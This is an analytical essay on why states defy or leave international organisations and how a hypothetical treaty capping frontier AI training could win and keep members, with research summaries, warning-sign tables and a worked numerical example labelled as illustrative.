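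Hungary and Poland relocated nobody. The Czech Republic offered 50 places and took 12 people, according to PILA's *CJEU says Hungary, Poland and the Czech Republic violated EU law* (2020). All member states together relocated about 35,000 people, out of the 160,000 planned under the two decisions.

The three states' combined share was only about 10,000, so their refusal accounts for less than a tenth of the shortfall. Fewer people qualified than planners had expected, because the scheme covered only nationalities whose asylum claims usually succeeded, and arrivals in Greece fell after the EU's March 2016 deal with Turkey. The total shortfall was therefore a poor measure of defiance.

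The vote also poorly predicted which states would comply. Romania voted against the decision and then took more than 700 people. Poland voted for it, according to the Italian news agency AGI's *EU greenlights divisive plan to relocate 120,000 refugees* (2015), but the government elected there the next month refused to carry it out.

None of the refusing states gave notice to leave the EU. Membership brought them subsidies and access to a large market, and defying this one decision put little of that at risk. They easily met the participation condition but failed the compliance condition.

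In 2024 the EU adopted a new migration law, due to apply from mid-2026. Every member still has to help states under pressure, but it can choose between accepting asylum seekers, paying, and sending other support such as staff or equipment. The reference price is €20,000 for each person a state declines to take. Hungary and Poland voted against the law, but it replaced an obligation that some governments had refused to carry out with one they could meet in several ways. An AI agreement could offer the same choice for contributions to its budget or inspection teams. It couldn't let a state pay for permission to exceed the training limit, because the money wouldn't make the resulting system safer.

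### How often states leave, and why

*Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026) lists 488 exits since 1914, compiled from news archives. About 80% were voluntary withdrawals and the rest were suspensions. States withdrew 387 times between 1914 and 2022, or three or four times a year across 534 organisations, and the number hasn't risen in recent years. Withdrawals peaked in 1935–1940, when the Axis powers and others left the League of Nations and the International Labour Organization, and in 1949–1952, when the Soviet Union and its neighbours left several global bodies.

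Rich democracies such as Australia, Canada, France, the Netherlands, Britain and the United States are among the states that have left international organisations most often. They also belong to many, so they have had more opportunities to leave.

Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas argue that states usually withdraw to force a change they couldn't get from inside. States are most likely to leave when their preferences have moved away from the other members' or when their power is declining, because a declining state expects to have less influence later. They find no consistent link between withdrawal and populism or nationalism, although both have contributed to particular exits.

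When one state leaves, others don't usually follow, but they are more likely to if that state is powerful. Eight states left the UN Industrial Development Organization between 2012 and 2017 after Britain withdrew. They may have been following Britain or shared its complaints.

By some calculations, governments carry out about 10% of their threats to withdraw. In 2018 President Trump threatened to leave the Universal Postal Union, won lower costs for the United States and cancelled the withdrawal before the waiting period ended. About half of the states that leave an organisation later return.

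A threat to leave is still informative, because exit is otherwise so rare. In a dataset covering 1945 to 2014, members withdrew about once per 860 years of membership. If one threat in ten leads to exit, a state that threatens to leave is many times more likely to do so than an ordinary member, though it will probably stay.

*Exit from International Organizations* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2025) reports that after a country exits, political-risk firms are more likely to downgrade it and other states are less likely to sign treaties with it. But it finds limited material losses on average, at least for economic organisations. These consequences may not restrain a government that expects large gains from training its own frontier system.

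Their data are a limited guide to an AI ban. They cover only organisations with a secretariat and regular meetings, so they leave out North Korea's withdrawal from the non-proliferation treaty and Japan's from the naval treaty, the exits most like those that would threaten an AI agreement. And if rising states prefer to wait for a stronger bargaining position, as the researchers argue, a middle power nearing the frontier may show no discontent until it can leave safely.

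### Whether being outvoted predicts exit

*International Authority, Democracies, and Exit from International Organizations* (Daßler and Heinkelmann-Wild, 2021) tests whether voting rules affect withdrawal, using 188 withdrawals from 1945 to 2014. It compares organisations that take binding decisions by majority vote with all others, accounting for differences such as size, subject and how far a state's preferences were from the other members'.

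Binding majority voting more than doubled the estimated probability that a state would leave in a given year. The effect was strongest for democracies whose preferences differed greatly from other members' preferences. It was close to zero where preferences were similar, and too small to distinguish from zero for autocracies.

They attribute the difference to the choices facing an outvoted democratic government. If it carries out an unpopular decision, its voters may punish it. If it refuses, other voters will object that it is breaking the law. If it blames the organisation, it encourages the public to turn against membership. An autocratic government has less to fear from its public, so it can accept defeat more easily.

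The absolute risk is small. At the average rate, a 20-member organisation would lose a member about once every 43 years, and at twice that rate, about once every 21 or 22 years. An AI ban would probably lose members faster, since few of the organisations in the data forbid anything as valuable as AI.

The study is a conference paper, and other research partly disagrees with it. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas report no systematic link between an organisation's authority and withdrawal. *The tyranny of the majority?*, a later version of the voting study by Heinkelmann-Wild and Daßler, again found that majority voting makes exit more likely, but also that giving powers to independent bodies makes it less likely. Their 2021 paper had found the opposite about independent bodies. If majority voting drives members away and independent bodies help to keep them, the two effects could cancel out in a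 measure of authority that combines them, which might explain the disagreement.

These studies measure the voting rule and the distance between members' preferences, not how many votes a state lost. They therefore support a narrower claim, that a democracy that disagrees with most other members is more likely to leave if those members can bind it. Many middle powers in the imagined AI council fit that description. For an autocracy in the same position, quiet disobedience may be a better warning than talk of leaving.

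### When strong states lose control

Powerful members leave too. The United States gave notice to UNESCO in December 1983 and left a year later, after other states had repeatedly outvoted it. Assistant Secretary of State Gregory Newell said the threat of withdrawal would speed up reform, but according to Lipscy, serious reform came only in 1999, under a new director general.

The United States rejoined UNESCO in 2003, left again in 2018 and came back in 2023, partly to stop China from gaining influence in its absence. In 2025 it announced that it would leave again on 31 December 2026.

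On 7 January 2026 Trump announced that the United States would leave 66 international bodies, about half of them part of the United Nations. This was a smaller withdrawal than it sounds, because the list included only a handful of the roughly 90 formal intergovernmental organisations the country belongs to. Some of the listed bodies, such as the UN University, don't have states as members.

Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas observe that the administration proposed leaving smaller bodies in which the US had less influence. It didn't propose leaving the UN as a whole, where the US has a Security Council veto, or the World Bank, where the US has the most votes. But many of the smaller bodies also work on development, the environment or gender, which the administration didn't want to support, so we can't tell from the list how much the lack of influence mattered by itself.

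*The Cooptation Dilemma* (Heinkelmann-Wild, Kruck and Zangl, 2024) offers a longer-term explanation for why a founder turns against its own institution. The founder first shares control with a few like-minded partners. The excluded states protest, so the founder admits more of them to win their support. Each new member with different interests makes it harder for the founder to get what it wants, and may eventually make it harder to block what it opposes. The founder can't easily expel states that now have a say, so it sets up smaller bodies that it can control.

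The researchers' main case is world trade. The United States has increasingly made trade deals with smaller groups, and it has blocked the appointment of judges to the WTO's appeals body. Presidents of both parties did this, which is evidence against attributing it to one leader's views. However, the researchers chose trade because they expected the problem to be especially severe there. Intelsat is a partial counterexample, since the United States gave up its majority of the votes and stayed.

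This argument raises a problem for the voting rules suggested for the 20-state council. Requiring every group's agreement would reassure middle powers, but it would also give a frontier state a reason to settle important questions privately with its rival.

A regime can survive a founder's departure. *After Exit* (Heinkelmann-Wild 2021) studied 115 cases since 1945 in which the United States withdrew from a multilateral institution or ended its commitment to one. Institutions were more likely to survive if other powerful members took over leadership or if the institution had strong capacities of its own. They were less likely to survive if the problem couldn't be solved without the United States. The first Trump administration left both the Paris climate agreement and the 2015 Iran nuclear deal. The Paris agreement continued, but Iran stopped complying with the nuclear deal. A limit on frontier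 training would be closer to the nuclear deal, because the remaining members couldn't make up for unrestricted American development.

An organisation's design may help in less extreme cases. Debre and Dijkstra (2020) studied 150 organisations in *Institutional design for a post-liberal order* and found that those with large staffs were less likely to die, while flexible treaty terms such as withdrawal clauses made no measurable difference. Strong organisations may attract more staff and more support, so hiring people won't necessarily save a weak one. But a permanent technical staff could at least continue inspections while governments argued.

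### Warning signs in an AI agreement

One sign alone seldom proves much. Suppose one member in 20 is preparing to break an AI agreement. If these cheating members delay inspections 60% of the time and honest ones 15%, a state that delays has about a 17% chance of being a cheat. Suppose half of the cheating members also make unexplained chip purchases, but only 5% of honest ones do. If the two signs are independent within each group, a state that shows both has about a 68% chance of being a cheat. They may not be independent, because an honest government building a large public data centre might buy many chips and ask inspectors to wait until the site is finished.

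| Warning sign | First response | When the response makes matters worse |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed inspections | Set a new date within weeks, and offer inspectors from a country the state trusts | The state fears spying, and inspectors use the delay to demand access to unrelated sites |
| Unexplained chip purchases | Ask where the chips are and visit the site, then pause deliveries if the answers don't match | The pause drives the state to smugglers or a supplier outside the agreement |
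| Hedging memberships | Ask what the state has promised the other body, and strengthen its guarantee of access | Members demand that it choose, and it chooses the rival |
| Demands to reopen terms | Consider them with other members' complaints at a scheduled review | The review is years away and the state can already build a frontier system |
| Late contributions | Agree a repayment plan | Members suspend the votes of a state that already loses most of them |
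| A frontier state moves decisions into private talks | Require the council to approve the results, and allow faster decisions on urgent matters | The council gives up its control over the training limit to keep the frontier state interested |

Joining another AI body, such as the World AI Cooperation Organization, is the weakest of these signs, because a state may only want a second supplier. It is more worrying if the state also stops sending senior officials to the agreement's council or promises the other body something the agreement forbids.

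Demands to reopen terms are the hardest to handle. If one government wins a private concession by threatening to leave, others with the same complaint will try the same threat. But members may lose a state whose complaint was reasonable if they refuse to discuss its demand. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas recommend regular reviews for all members rather than answering each demand separately. An AI agreement would also need a rule that triggers an early review when a state's computing capacity passes a set level, because a dissatisfied state near the frontier can do the most damage.

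Members should decide these responses before anyone triggers them. If every purchase above a certain number of chips leads to an inspection within 30 days, allies and rivals are treated alike, whereas an inspection ordered after a political quarrel looks like punishment. The rule should also specify what inspectors would need to find to clear the state, so that an honest government can end the matter quickly.

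If a state gives notice that it will leave, the other members have time to respond, because most international organisations have a waiting period of six months to a year. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas advise the remaining members not to treat the announcement as final. Members of an AI agreement should use the waiting period to negotiate, while continuing inspections and preparing for the state to leave. They should also let it return, but only after inspectors have examined what it trained while outside.

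## A worked example of securing consent to a limit on frontier AI training

Suppose the United States and China agree to cap the computing power that anyone may use to train an AI system, and invite other states to join. Members may run only models that the agreement's technical body has approved, and the frontier states promise them access to the best approved models. Negotiators have to win over a low-income state, a middle power that supplies chipmaking equipment, and a rising state that could train its own frontier systems within a few years.

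The agreement and the three states are fictional, and all the numbers are illustrative. Other numbers would give other answers.

### Each state's choice

The three-state voting model set the value of staying outside at zero. Here each state compares two yearly values:

Value inside = safety + (chance of access × value of access) + payment − cost of compliance

Value outside = safety enjoyed anyway + own or open-weight development − penalties

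The chance of access is the probability that the frontier states keep their promise in a given year. "Safety enjoyed anyway" is the protection the cap still gives the state, assuming the agreement goes ahead without that state. Penalties include lost sales and restrictions on buying chips.

| | Chip supplier | Low-income state | Rising state, first year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety inside | 3 | 1 | 2 |
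| Chance × value of access | 0.5 × 4 = 2 | 0.5 × 2 = 1 | 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 |
| Payment | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cost of compliance | 3 | 0.5 | 2 |
| **Value inside** | **2** | **1.5** | **3.2** |
| Safety enjoyed anyway | 2 | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| Own or open-weight development | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Penalties | 1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| **Value outside** | **2.5** | **1.3** | **2.5** |

The table assigns a higher value to access than to a state's own development. *The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) gives some support for this by arguing that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies.

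### The chip supplier and the low-income state

The chip supplier refuses because membership is worth 2 and staying out is worth 2.5. It would join if the chance of access reached 0.625, and a chance of 0.8 would make membership worth 3.2. A cash payment of 0.5 a year would also be just enough for it to join. Negotiators could instead raise the penalty from 1 to 1.5, but the supplier might retaliate by withholding equipment.

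The low-income state joins because it gives up little. But its margin is only 0.2, and it stays only while the chance of access is at least 0.4. It would refuse if every member had to pay 0.3 a year towards inspections, so the frontier states should pay for them.

Nobody can measure the chance of access, and the American cut-off of June 2026 supports both low and high estimates. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the government gave no details of its security concern in its letter. But the cut-off was short and covered only two models, so a yearly figure of 0.5 may be too low. The risk remained after the controls were lifted, however. Hindustan Times' *Why the US restricted & then restored Anthropic's most powerful AI models* quotes the letter lifting them, in which the US Commerce Department reserved the right to require a licence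 again.

### The rising state

Some real countries are roughly in the rising state's position. In January 2025, Dennis and colleagues named France, Canada and the United Arab Emirates as countries whose companies were pursuing frontier capabilities and might eventually reach them.

The rising state's figures assume that negotiators have raised the chance of access to 0.8. At 0.5, membership would be worth only 2 a year, and the state would immediately refuse to join. Negotiators may have to convince it that 0.8 is realistic. Financial Express' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's powerful AI models* reports that the June order came only days after Anthropic had extended early access to Indian companies and developers.

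Membership is worth 3.2 every year, while staying outside is worth 2.5 at first and 0.5 more each year as the state acquires chips and engineers.

| Year | Inside | Outside | Total inside so far | Total outside so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2 | 2.5 | 3.2 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 3.2 | 3.0 | 6.4 | 5.5 |
| 3 | 3.2 | 3.5 | 9.6 | 9.0 |
| 4 | 3.2 | 4.0 | 12.8 | 13.0 |

Without discounting, the state accepts a three-year agreement and refuses a four-year one. But it would gain 0.3 by leaving the three-year agreement at the start of the third year, so the state meets the participation condition over the whole term and fails the compliance condition in the last year.

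Impatience makes this harder to notice. With a discount factor of 0.9, the state would narrowly accept four years (about 11.00 against 10.95), but it would still want to leave after two years.

The value of leaving the cap can grow over two years even if a state obeys it and becomes no more capable. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models a pause between a leading country and a follower whose computing power keeps growing while neither trains stronger systems. At the start of the pause, a secret programme would need 12 months to catch up with the leader. After two years it would need only 5.7 months, although the visible gap between the two countries hasn't changed.

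The leader therefore has less and less time to respond to cheating, and deterring it takes more and more monitoring. In Gan's main example, both countries still find the agreement worth its monitoring costs at reviews up to month 18.9. If monitoring costs half as much, that date moves to month 31.8, and if it costs twice as much, they never agree. Gan chose the national values in his model for illustration, so these dates aren't forecasts, but they suggest that an agreement can become unstable even while both countries are obeying it.

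### Choosing the package

Tightening the cap beyond an agreed schedule, or ending a member's access, should require a majority within every group of states, as in the 20-state council. If the council can't agree, members keep their access.

The rising state needs this protection most before it signs. Suppose a simple majority could tighten the cap, adding 1 a year to the state's compliance cost. If the state expects a 20% chance of this each year, membership is worth 3.0 instead of 3.2, and its whole gain over three years disappears. The chip supplier could accept that risk when it signed, but if the cap were then tightened, the value of its membership would fall from 3.2 to 2.2 and it would do better outside.

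Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls by two-thirds each year, so the agreed schedule would have to lower the cap about as fast.

**Compensation.** The frontier states should place a deposit with a third party, and an independent panel should pay it out in any year when access stops without good reason. This helps with the compliance condition more than the other ways to secure access do.

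In a year without access, membership is worth nothing to the chip supplier (3 − 3) and staying outside is worth 2.5, so the supplier would need a payout of 2.5 to remain. The low-income state would get 0.5 inside and 1.3 outside, so it would need 0.8. If the chance of access is 0.8, these payouts raise the average yearly value of membership by 0.5 for the supplier, to 3.7, and by 0.16 for the low-income state, to about 2.3.

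The deposit should also make a cut-off less likely, though nobody can say whether it would raise the chance of avoiding one to 0.8. Even if that chance stayed at 0.5, the payouts would make membership worth 3.25 to the chip supplier and 1.9 to the low-income state, and both would still join. The rising state would not, because it doesn't receive these payouts. If the frontier states cut it off, it should be free to leave at once.

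Sharing access may be a smaller sacrifice for the frontier states than it appears. Scholefield and colleagues report a suggestion that sharing AI could appeal to frontier states that want a larger share of the world market.

The ban on the rising state's own frontier training should last three years. After that, the state could train under inspection if it met safety conditions. By then, staying outside for another three years would be worth 13.5 to the state, and membership under a renewed ban only 9.6. To get the state to sign a renewal, the frontier states would have to add at least 1.3 a year to what they offer.

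The other two states don't need an expiry date, because their values don't change from year to year. They could remain members under the same cap.

In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) recommends a similar sequence, in which an agreement would begin with a fixed period for a new organisation to work out the conditions for resuming development safely. He warns that developers who expect a limit to expire will spend the final months preparing to train as soon as it does. The technical body should therefore publish its conditions by the end of the second year, so that the rising state prepares for inspected rather than unrestricted training.

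**Exit cost.** The frontier states should promise the rising state a payment of 1, which it receives only if it is still a member at the end of the third year. If it left early, it would gain 0.3 but lose the payment. With the payment, the three-year agreement is worth 10.6 to the rising state, compared with 9.0 if it stays outside. A frontier state that cut off the rising state's access without the panel's approval would still owe the money.

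A payment of 0.3 would be just enough if everyone's estimates were right. The larger sum keeps the state in the agreement even if the value of staying outside grows by 0.8 a year instead of 0.5. If that value grows by 0.9 a year, the state would still sign but would leave after the first year.

The payment would also persuade the rising state to sign for four years, since signing would be worth 13.8 to it and not signing 13.0. Negotiators should still avoid a four-year term, because by leaving after two years the state would gain 0.3 in the third year and 0.8 in the fourth, which is more than the payment it would lose.

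Members also need to set a notice period for withdrawal. Finke suggests four months, which is shorter than in most of the 86 agreements he compares it with, because a state outside the agreement could suddenly buy enough chips to match the leading members, who would then need to be free to respond. Four months is too short when the rising state leaves in ordinary circumstances, so the agreement could require twelve months' notice in general and four when the technical body confirms that an outsider is close to exceeding the cap.

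### If open-weight models catch up

Suppose open-weight models become nearly as good as closed ones, and this doubles the value of "own or open-weight development" for every state that stays outside. The chip supplier now refuses to join, because its value outside rises from 2.5 to 4.0, while membership under the package is worth 3.7. The rising state also refuses, because three years outside are worth 15.0 to it and three years inside only 10.6. The low-income state still joins, because it has few chips to run the better models on. Membership is worth about 2.3 to it, compared with 1.8 outside.

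A cap on training wouldn't necessarily prevent this. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight Chinese model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, four times the ceiling in their draft treaty. If the computation needed falls by two-thirds each year, a developer could train an equally capable model below that ceiling after two years. This is one reason their draft restricts research as well as training.

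The value of open models depends on what a country needs AI for. Stanford FSI distinguishes uses for which "good enough" AI will do from those that need frontier AI. The gap between open and frontier models could also widen if developers learn to prevent distillation (training a weaker model on a stronger one's outputs), as they have in the scenario that Winter-Levy and his colleagues call Chokepoint World.

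Negotiators could respond by letting members run open models whenever their promised access fails. With a 20% chance of failure and open models worth 3, this adds 0.6 a year to the value of membership for the chip supplier, raising it to 4.3, and the supplier joins again. The change wouldn't persuade the rising state to join. For that, the frontier states would have to limit the release of powerful open models from the start, or let the rising state train under inspection much sooner.

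### If a serious accident happens

Now suppose open models stay as they were, but a serious AI accident doubles the value every state places on safety. Outsiders still get part of the protection, so their safety benefit doubles too.

Safety is now worth 6 to the chip supplier as a member and 4 as an outsider. Even on the original terms, with no package and a 0.5 chance of access, membership is worth 5.0 and staying out 4.5, so the supplier now joins. It joins only because members are better protected than outsiders. If the whole increase of 3 had reached outsiders too, staying out would have been worth 5.5, and the supplier would still have refused.

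The accident hardly affects the low-income state's choice, raising its margin only from 0.2 to 0.3, because the state already gets nine-tenths of the protection without joining. The rising state, with a 0.8 chance of access, would now sign for up to five years instead of three. It would also have no reason to leave before the fourth year, so a three-year agreement would need no exit cost.

| State | Original terms | With the package | Package, after open models catch up | Original terms, after an accident |
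|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip supplier, yearly | Refuses (2.0 against 2.5) | Joins (3.7 against 2.5) | Refuses (3.7 against 4.0) | Joins (5.0 against 4.5) |
| Low-income state, yearly | Joins (1.5 against 1.3) | Joins (2.3 against 1.3) | Joins (2.3 against 1.8) | Joins (2.5 against 2.2) |
| Rising state, three years with a 0.8 chance of access | Signs, then leaves after two years (9.6 against 9.0) | Signs and stays (10.6 against 9.0) | Refuses (10.6 against 15.0) | Signs and stays (15.6 against 13.5) |

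*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) finds a stronger effect in a model of two superpowers. When both see the cost of losing control of superintelligence as high enough, each prefers a moratorium to a race. The paper is a preprint, and its result depends on each power's own choice affecting the risk of catastrophe. A low-income state's choice barely affects that risk, so an accident is more likely to get the frontier states to negotiate than to get every other state to sign.

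In another of the model's outcomes, the leading country pauses and the weaker one races because it sees a chance to overtake. A rising state might also behave this way if it thought the accident would not affect it.

An accident could also make frontier governments more reluctant to share their models. If the chip supplier's chance of access fell below 0.375, it would again refuse the original terms, despite its greater fear of AI. The low-income state would also refuse if its chance fell below 0.35.

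### What the sums leave out

**Pride and status.** Under the package, the chip supplier gains 1.2 a year by joining, so it would refuse if it valued avoiding a subordinate position at more than that. Some of what looks like pride may be caution about later demands. In Reed's account of Anton Leicht's argument, a dominant AI power might demand land or a military base from a country that had no economic leverage to resist. The example's figures don't include that risk.

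The supplier's compliance cost of 3 would fall mostly on a few companies and laboratories, while the safety benefit would be spread over the whole population. The companies would have more reason to lobby than the public, and they could defeat an agreement that was good for the country. A new government may also abandon its predecessor's promises. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives the example of a 2023 American order that made developers of powerful AI share safety details with the government, a requirement that disappeared after a change of administration.

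The example assumes that the frontier states want the cap, but they have politics and interests of their own. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) finds that a country with an 80% chance of winning the AI race might still prefer a treaty, given plausible values for victory and catastrophe. If the country didn't prefer one, the weaker side could offer it concessions.

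Errors in some of these estimates matter much more than errors in others. If the chip supplier placed no value on safety, it would still join under the package, because joining would be worth 0.7 to it and staying out 0.5. But it would refuse if compliance cost it 4.3 instead of 3. Negotiators should therefore spend more effort estimating what the cap would cost the supplier's industry than persuading its government that AI is dangerous.

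The penalty for staying outside is also hard to predict, because it depends on other countries' policies. The Standard's editorial *Handshakes and the 'Silicon Curtain'* reports that in November 2026 the US Commerce Department moved to restrict remote access to advanced chips through overseas data centres, which would increase the penalty. It also reports that Kazakhstan takes part in both Pax Silica and the Chinese-led AI organisation. Access to a second supplier through such an organisation would reduce the penalty.

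Governments may bluff, because they know their own positions better than negotiators do and have reason to exaggerate. If the rising state claimed that its value outside was growing by 1 a year instead of 0.5, the payment needed to keep it in the agreement would appear to be 1.6 instead of 0.3. Negotiators can check such a claim against the chips the state has ordered, the electricity it has contracted for and the engineers it employs. Large chip purchases would be a warning sign after the agreement is signed, but before then they may be an attempt to raise the payment.
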